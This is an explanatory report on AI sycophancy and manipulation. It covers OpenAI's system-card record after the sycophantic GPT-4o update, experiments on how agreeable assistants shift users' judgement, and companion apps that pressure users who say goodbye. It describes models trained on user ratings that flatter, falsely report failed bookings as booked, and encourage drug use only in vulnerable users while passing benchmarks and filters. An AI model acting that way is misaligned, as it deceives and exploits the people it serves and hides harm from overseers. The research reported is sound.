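- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
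- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In the short post, OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. Most of the public evidence on whether it kept these promises is in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

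OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy and trained the model to avoid it. Experts had warned in Fortune (2025) that fully fixing the problem would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but if OpenAI used similar scoring for training and testing, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects.

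OpenAI's later system cards do not show whether the improvement lasted. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contain no sycophancy score. Neither do the safety sections of *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT. OpenAI may still run the test privately. It now publishes results on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. These are valuable, but a model that discourages users from depending on it could still praise a bad business plan.

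OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour is harder to judge, because the company publishes system cards for models it releases, so a blocked launch might leave no public trace. The cards show that OpenAI has released models despite worse scores on some of these tests. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the previous month's version, though better than August's. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm than its predecessor. The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for paying users, had a larger decline. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its replies complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model, so the rate of violations tripled.

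OpenAI said it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol on real users. This is better evidence than it had in April 2025, because it was now looking for harmful replies instead of asking whether users liked the model. The simulations are also deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary use. But harmful replies are rare enough that a small trial can easily miss an increase, and OpenAI acknowledged with GPT-5.1 that such measurements have wide error bars. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 conversations, OpenAI would expect two in a trial of 200,000, and seeing four would be weak evidence that the rate had doubled.

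OpenAI has improved its offline tests. In March 2026 it began using simulated users who respond to what the model writes, so that a test conversation can go wrong gradually, as real ones do. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes another method. OpenAI removed identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and automatically checked the results for disallowed content and deception. A similar check might have detected HH's sycophancy before any user saw the model.

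Outsiders have found the published results hard to interpret. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 system card gave almost no detail about what its benchmarks tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that the mental health tests check whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policy rather than whether it helps the user, which matters more.

OpenAI has also communicated more about small updates. The August 2026 card includes separate scores for the versions of GPT-5.5 Instant released in May and June. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant still had limitations, such as stilted answers in Korean and Japanese. According to TechRound, release notes from March 2026 announced a small update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI had promised to announce such changes, and it did so here, but the phrasing resembles the tendency to prolong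 conversations that testers had noticed in HH.

There is less evidence on the remaining promises. OpenAI had described an alpha phase for interested users. Something similar happened with GPT-5.5, when nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on many examples of how the Model Spec applies, and new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. OpenAI introduced those tests in response to the risks of powerful agents acting without permission, and they provide little evidence about flattery. The cards do not show how much weight OpenAI now gives to its testers' impressions.

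Usage remained a priority at OpenAI. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, some of whom had complained that it was cold. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 followed in November. OpenAI described the Instant version as more conversational, and Fortune (2026) reported that its developers had considered feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. This release also did slightly worse on emotional reliance. The timing doesn't prove that the push for more users caused the decline, and OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the decline it measured among real users.

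## What agreement does to a user's trust and judgement in one conversation

OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 showed that people liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it did not show how the flattery affected their judgement. Experiments can measure both by randomly assigning people to an agreeable or a critical assistant, then asking what they think of it and what they intend to do next. The main evidence on personal advice is Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, published in *Science* in March 2026. It measured how often assistants take the user's side and included three experiments with 2,405 people.

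### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and seven open models, on three sets of messages. The first held 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum on personal disputes, all with verdicts against the poster. The third held 6,560 statements about actions that could hurt the user or someone else, such as a plan to lie about having sent documents. Their endorsement rate is the share of replies that approved of the user's action, counting only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

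On the advice requests, the models' endorsement rate averaged 87%, compared with 39% for human advisers (Reddit commenters and professional columnists). The models cleared the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes, where the human rate was zero because of how the researchers had chosen the posts. On the harmful actions, the models' endorsement rate averaged 47%, and there was no human figure for comparison.

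The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points. It does not mean that models affirmed users about one and a half times as often. For the advice requests, the human rate was 39% and the model rate was 87%, which is a gap of 48 points but a relative increase of more than 120%. For the Reddit posts, a relative increase would be meaningless because the human rate was zero. Stanford University's announcement ties the figure of 49 to the advice requests and the Reddit posts, whose gaps of 48 and 51 points average about 49. The 2025 preprint gave 47 for the advice requests and 50 overall, also in points.

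The endorsement rate leaves out most of the replies. According to the preprint's appendix, Cheng and colleagues excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests, and 68% of the human ones, because they were neutral or only implied approval. Human annotators could not reliably agree on which replies were neutral and which implied approval. The appendix's figures imply that the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of all their replies, and people in about 12%. The difference in explicit disapproval is larger, at 19% of people's replies and 3% of the models'.

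The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. Every poster in the sample was at fault, so a model guessing at random would have judged about half of them not at fault. On the advice requests, though, the models approved far more often than random guessing can explain.

### Three experiments on quarrels

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum. In one, the narrator tells relatives at Christmas about a pregnancy, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law cries for the rest of the holiday. Reddit readers had blamed the narrator in all four disputes, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either an approving reply or a critical one that agreed with the Reddit readers, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and answered questions on seven-point scales.

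In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases. The approving version was realistic, since the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often when given the same conversations.

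The table shows how the average answers of people who got approval differed from those of people who got criticism.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Own quarrel, live chat (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's capability | +6% | +8% |
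| Trust in the assistant's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

The second experiment gave similar results, with belief in being right up 43% and willingness to repair down 21%. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. Even so, one short chat raised belief in being right by about one point out of seven and lowered willingness to repair by about half a point. A company that looked only at ratings would have seen modestly higher quality scores and a sizeable rise in the intention to return.

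The messages participants wrote are the study's closest measure of behaviour. Among people who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. One possible reason is that the approving replies rarely raised the other person's point of view. In the live chats, the approving version did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical version. This analysis was exploratory, so it can only suggest a cause.

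In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it swayed them just as much. Participants seemed not to notice bias. When they wrote about their impressions of the live chat, 7% of those who had received approval described the assistant as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had received criticism.

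### What the quarrel experiments leave open

None of the three experiments had a neutral group. In the live chats, the critical assistant was instructed to consider the user wrong whatever the story, so the experiment compared approval with condemnation. Criticism may have caused some of the gap by making people doubt themselves, but the data can't show how much. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval.

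It is also unclear how many participants should have apologised. In the imagined disputes, the only standard was Reddit readers' verdict. For the live chats, the researchers asked for low-stakes quarrels in which either side could have a reasonable case. Some of those participants were presumably in the right, so an approving reply was accurate and they had no need to apologise. The assistant's stance does influence people, which is worrying when it depends so little on what they did, but the results don't show that approval made the average participant's judgement worse.

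The study measured participants' intentions but did not check whether they later acted on them, for example by calling a sister or apologising to a flatmate. All participants lived in the United States and used English, and norms about apology and blame differ elsewhere.

Research on political opinions has used more comparison groups. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which some people discussed gun control with a validating, a questioning or an ordinary chatbot, while others talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarises the effects on political attitudes: ordinary models had none, while models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge people sometimes shifted their views. Experiments that compare only a flattering model with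 a challenging one may therefore overstate the effect of an ordinary assistant, at least in politics, where people have often heard the arguments before.

### Accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. The baseline was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. The objective version had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, while remaining respectful. The softly sycophantic version looked for what was reasonable in the user's view and disagreed very gently. The strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

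Before involving any users, Naveed and Fain ran the four versions through standard tests. All scored 53% or 54% on a general-knowledge exam, so the instructions had barely affected the model's accuracy there, but they greatly affected how it responded under pressure. In one test, a simulated user kept arguing against the model's answer. In another, the model judged 1,591 disputes twice, once from each party's point of view.

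| Version | Correct after repeated pushback | Disputes in which it cleared both parties |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% |
| Baseline | 60% | 25% |
| Softly sycophantic | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% |

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions: whether social media needs stronger moderation, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The objective version scored lowest on five-point scales for respect, trust and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.26 and 4.41 for the baseline. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the baseline on any measure. People therefore trusted the ordinary assistant about as much as a version that abandoned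 nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

That doesn't mean they preferred wrong answers, because they were discussing opinions and never saw the tests in which the versions differed so much in accuracy. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, and the large gap in respect suggests that manner mattered. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. If people mainly disliked the tone, a company could keep the accuracy and raise the ratings by having the assistant disagree more graciously, but rewording wouldn't help much if they disliked the disagreement itself.

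The study found little sign that flattery harmed anyone. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the baseline, but the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Another 198 people got feedback on two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts and the others added 7 to 9, but an automated grader found no difference in final quality. These emails were easy to write, and a flattering assistant might do more damage to a job application or a business plan.

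Hall and Hart (2026) found a clearer benefit from being challenged. In their experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, 438 people picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the study, people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one.

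People's feeling that they have learned something is weak evidence that they have, and they may write more only because they are defending themselves. But longer, more developed messages suggest that the challenge made people think. Hall and Hart also used real relationship problems, which are closer than a debate about plastics to the situations that worry researchers.

### When more flattery earns less approval

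The most substantial contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who studied 1,500 people making real choices. Each participant did ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to a stranger. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning and later made a final choice. In between, they chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, or had no chat.

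The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it drew people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chat. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow. Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, since someone who wants to give generously may have good reasons. But in tasks with correct answers, the chat also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

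The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gap less, so flattery distorted choices. Even then, people with opposite leanings ended up no further apart than if they had not used AI. Participants rated this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that was weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest existing models may already be about as validating as users want.

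Other experiments indicate that the way an assistant agrees affects trust. In a small study, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) assigned each of 224 people to one of four chatbots, with about 56 people per chatbot. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and either adapted its stance to the user's or kept its own. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the study as finding that agreement without flattery raised trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports that, in the same study, trust fell when the chatbot combined agreement with a very friendly manner, because people found it fake or manipulative.

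The first quarrel experiment in the *Science* paper had a similar result. It also varied whether the reply was plain or had the tone of a close friend. Approval raised trust in the assistant's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply was plain, but the estimates imply almost no rise when it was friendly. The uncertainty is wide, but two experiments now suggest that effusive approval seems less honest. However, approval also made people more convinced that they were right in the quarrel, and the friendly tone made no difference to the size of that effect.

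Users may also trust an assistant that takes no side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people gave a balanced chatbot an average trust score of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for a chatbot that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The groups seem to have had only about 30 people each, and the difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots may be due to chance, but both scored significantly higher than the opposing one. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot least even though they praised its logical arguments.

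### What users notice

People can recognise strong sycophancy when researchers ask about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which users rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots designed to be less so, a very large difference. They saw it most clearly in uncritical agreement and fawning, and much less in how excited the chatbot sounded. But people who are asked about flattery know to look for it. In the quarrel experiments, where researchers asked only for general impressions, people called the approving assistant objective about as often as the critical one.

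Noshin and colleagues studied how people detect sycophancy on their own, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. The easiest sign to spot was praise at the start of a reply, which many users found more irritating than harmful. Undeserved agreement was harder to detect. Some users tested ChatGPT on subjects they knew well, and one proposed deliberately weak business ideas to see whether it would object. Others pretended to be a different person, asked Claude or Gemini the same question, or noticed that the answer changed when they reworded the question.

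These methods are sensible, but they require suspicion, effort and often knowledge that the user doesn't have. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample is mostly people who had already noticed something, and it can't show how many users never notice. Not everyone who noticed objected. Some users who were isolated or coping with trauma wanted affirmation and valued it.

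Flattery can work even when people recognise it. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people felt better and gave a computer higher ratings after it praised them, even when they knew the praise was insincere. They also point out that flattery between people often has an audience. A colleague who overhears it may roll their eyes, and the person being flattered may notice. Conversations with an assistant are usually private, so nobody else is there to react.

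### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, and people preferred approval. Three other studies included an ordinary assistant, and extra flattery did not clearly raise ratings above that assistant's in any of them. It made no significant difference in Naveed and Fain's study or, by Lee's account, in Hall and Hart's, and it lowered ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Ratings therefore seem to rise as an assistant becomes less critical, level off at about the amount of flattery in current models, and possibly fall beyond that.

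This pattern suggests that companies have little to gain from making assistants more sycophantic, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that sycophancy showed no upward trend across 102 models. But it also means that a company that made its assistant much more candid could expect worse ratings, at least at first. OpenAI's A/B test fits the pattern less well, because users preferred the more flattering version, though they may have liked other changes in it. None of these experiments lasted more than one sitting, so they can't show whether people tire of flattery over weeks.

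Some of the remaining differences arise because compliments are easier to notice than agreement. Compliments can seem insincere, whereas agreement looks like an independent opinion that happens to match the user's own. A company that removed the compliments but kept the agreement might therefore increase trust without making the assistant more trustworthy. Novices find it especially hard to notice unwarranted agreement. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept beginners from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

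Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with correct answers and tasks that depended on preferences, or between moral and other tasks. A lack of right answers therefore can't by itself explain why agreement looked harmful in the quarrels and fairly harmless in the economic choices. It may still contribute, because a user can catch an assistant that agrees to something false but has no right answer to check against when asking about a quarrel, where the assistant has also heard only one side.

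The content of the replies may be a better explanation. The ordinary AI in the economic tasks favoured the user's leaning, but more than a third of its arguments opposed that leaning. People's choices converged more when it gave a greater share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. The approving assistant in the live quarrels hardly ever mentioned how the other person might see things. A biased adviser can still be useful if it tells people something they hadn't considered. Users who know that it leans their way can allow for the bias, but that doesn't help them account for a point of view it never mentions. This explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on comparing different studies with different tasks. Researchers could test it by keeping an assistant's verdict and tone the same and varying only whether it describes the other person's side.

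## How optimising for approval can produce manipulation of vulnerable users

In the experiments on quarrels, researchers instructed assistants to flatter people, and the assistants flattered everyone in a group alike. Training on users' ratings can be worse, because a model can learn to give harmful advice to the few users who reward it and sound advice to everyone else, if those few users' messages distinguish them. Researchers have produced this behaviour in simulations. Several companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, also put emotional pressure on users who say goodbye, but it is much less clear that training caused this.

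### How manipulation differs from sycophancy

A manipulative reply changes what the user believes or does by getting round their judgement, for example by playing on a fear, whereas a sycophantic one agrees or praises too readily. Manipulation need not involve a lie. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) covers persuasion that distorts or coerces as well as deception. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with persuasion based on the merits of the options. In their study of customer-service chatbots, a reply is exploitative if it uses something the customer has disclosed, such as anxiety or a shortage of money, to argue for accepting an offer or to pressure them to decide. Sympathising with the customer or explaining the costs does not count as exploitative.

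Sycophancy and manipulation can each occur without the other. An assistant that praises a bad café plan is sycophantic even if the praise doesn't push the owner towards anything new. An assistant that says a flight is booked when the booking failed is deceptive but not flattering. The two overlap when an assistant tells someone struggling with alcohol that a drink would do them good, because the answer both agrees with the user and exploits a weakness.

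### Training a model on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, because trying harmful advice on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four settings. Other language models then played the users and rated the assistant's answers.

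| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user discusses a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs | Support for what the user wanted to do | Encourage drug use, violence or theft, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help: a booking fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | Say that the booking had succeeded, discourage the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
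| Action advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks and encourage the user |
| Political questions: the user's wording reveals their views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users, and the conversations with especially good or bad ratings became thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. KTO, a method for ratings that don't come in pairs, then used these examples to update the model for the next round. The original model had mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

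The booking setting is more believable than the action-advice setting. In the action-advice setting, users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly afterwards, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. The booking setting doesn't need that assumption, because any user who can't see that the booking failed will be pleased to hear that it went through.

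### When only 2% of users are exploitable

In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers. That is implausible for therapy talk, since many people who ask for help would rate a hard truth above encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy-talk users into an exploitable group, whose background implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and a group described as independent. Only the exploitable users rewarded harmful encouragement.

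Even when exploitable users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising nearly everyone else appropriately. It gave different answers to two users whose stories were almost identical apart from their character traits. The result also held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, so the model could pick up other cues. The effect showed little sign of weakening when exploitable users were an even smaller share of the population.

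An invented example shows why training can favour this behaviour and why a company might miss it. Suppose that 98% of users rate sound advice 0.80 on average and harmful advice 0.20, while the other 2% rate sound advice 0.40 and harmful advice 0.90.

| Advice | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound for everyone | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.792 |
| Harmful for everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
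| Harmful only for the 2% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

A model that gave everyone harmful advice would do so badly that the company would withdraw it at once. The targeted model raises average approval by one percentage point, so the company's dashboard would show a small improvement and an A/B test would favour the launch. Breaking the ratings down by type of user would not expose the problem. Approval would stay the same among the 98% and rise from 0.40 to 0.90 among the vulnerable users, who would seem to benefit most from the update. To find the problem, the company would have to assess the advice directly instead of relying on the ratings.

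The exponential formula for training also shows why being rare does so little to protect these users. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the number of other users who would dislike the answer has no effect. With β at 0.05, a reward gap of 0.50 multiplies the odds of harmful advice by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the starting model gave vulnerable users harmful advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, it would do so in 96% of them at the optimum. Real training can fall well short of this, because the model has to produce some harmful answers before training can reinforce them, and it needs cues that distinguish vulnerable users from others.

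### Why safety data, filters and benchmarks fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix general safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

Second, they had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before the model trained on them. They tried several versions, including one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the vetoed answers as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In booking help, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This may be harder to detect than a lie, because a user who decides to stay at home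 may never learn that the booking failed.

The filters failed for two reasons. In booking help and action advice, the judge missed much of the subtler manipulation. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on a toxicity benchmark and two sycophancy benchmarks from the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. Models often scored about the same as before training, even when every simulated user had been exploitable, and there was no difference when only 2% had been. A benchmark of ordinary questions lacks the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so a model that treats most people well will pass it. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the therapy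 advice, so a company could wrongly believe the remedy had worked.

The harm persisted even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though it often wrote openly about deceiving them. A monitor that read this reasoning might therefore catch some cases, but such text doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer. A better test would use conversations like those in training, including ones with vulnerable users, but usually only the company has these.

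### What later experiments add

The main weakness of these results is that a language model simulated the feedback of vulnerable people. The assistant was also a small model. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still far smaller than the assistants most people use.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three of the four settings. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated exploitable users than other users. The gap shrank with model size in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84) but grew in action advice and political questions (+0.81 and +0.72).

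Results differed between therapy talk and action advice because the model had a different role and different cues about the user's vulnerability. In therapy talk, the instructions gave the model the role of therapist and explicitly described the user's vulnerability. In action advice, the model had to infer from the user's tone that they wanted validation. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the action-advice model the therapist role, larger models were no longer more harmful. When they also explicitly described users' vulnerability and made the two groups write alike, the pattern was close to that in therapy talk. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning, but also better at noticing and exploiting a tone that seeks validation. This is worrying for consumer assistants because people who want reassurance seldom say they are vulnerable.

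Other results are more encouraging. Models could also earn higher ratings in harmless ways, such as by asking the user a question, so they did not have to manipulate users to score well. Safety training before the ratings stage also protected some models in therapy conversations. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the training method matters too. Williams and colleagues used KTO to train on the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations in each round, so a rare harmful answer could have a large influence. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared several answers to the same prompt, which limits learning to things the model already does fairly often. But half of their simulated users were exploitable, so they did not retest the 2% result.

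Training a model to win a simulated audience's approval can also encourage deception, even when the model doesn't target particular users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Under one training method, the share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Both models wrote misleading sales pitches somewhat more often, though the share stayed below 3%. Real people partly shared the simulated audiences' preferences, choosing one trained model's pitches over the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

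There is also evidence that people give good ratings to advisers that manipulate them. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful. The researchers gave GPT-4o this objective, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce such an objective, but it suggests that users' ratings would not reveal one.

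### Goodbyes in companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps that people actually use respond when a user says goodbye. In three collections of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share was over half among some of the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user wants to stop, but an app that earns money from advertising or subscriptions may gain from keeping them.

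The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular apps. They call these "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with each companion before sending a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies overall used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai, Replika and Talkie in between. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none.

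The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The table shows how often the apps used each tactic and how it affected people in two later experiments.

| Tactic, with part of the reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
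| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

Some replies used more than one tactic, and another 3% simply ignored the goodbye.

The figures for messages come from an experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and could then leave or stay. Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply. Hinting at something more to say kept them longest, for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. Curiosity helped explain this effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that some wrote back briefly to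 protest. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

The last column comes from another 1,137 people, who read a short exchange and imagined having received the reply. Restraint, neglect and pressure to answer made them significantly more inclined to stop using the app. Fear of missing out did not, so the tactic that kept people longest did not seem to drive them away afterwards. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. The experiment partly contradicts that, because readers rated the message as significantly more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They apparently noticed something but did not mind enough to want to leave. Noticing may still offer some protection, because people who perceive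 an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity, according to a 2026 summary from the HBS AI Institute.

These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they abandoned an app. They also do not show that apps single out vulnerable users. The audit used new accounts or fresh conversations, and the pressure came after only four exchanges, so it seems to be the default for all users. Lonely users may find the pressure harder to resist, but the participants were not chosen for loneliness.

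### Did training or a designer cause it?

A clingy goodbye could come from training on engagement, the company's instructions to the model, or instructions users write when they create characters. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know how the behaviour arose.

Some companies do train companions to keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the makers of Chai did this. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would go on chatting, had the chatbot generate several replies, and showed the user the one with the highest score. This lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. In the simplest version, any further message from the user counted as a success, so an angry "let me go" counted as much as an interested question. Such a reward could easily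 favour clingy replies when a user says goodbye. Yet two years later Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps, so its case doesn't prove that engagement training caused the manipulation.

Meta has also optimised its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main reward came from trained annotators, but that Meta also selected training examples by predicting whether users would give a thumbs-up and whether they would reply within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions tested on the public increased engagement, one of them by 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. These gains don't show whether users stayed because the characters were better company or because they were harder to leave.

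What an assistant learns to do depends on which user signal it is trained on. Han and colleagues found that Meta's general assistant, when trained on heart reactions, said goodbye too often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reward for further messages would have the opposite effect.

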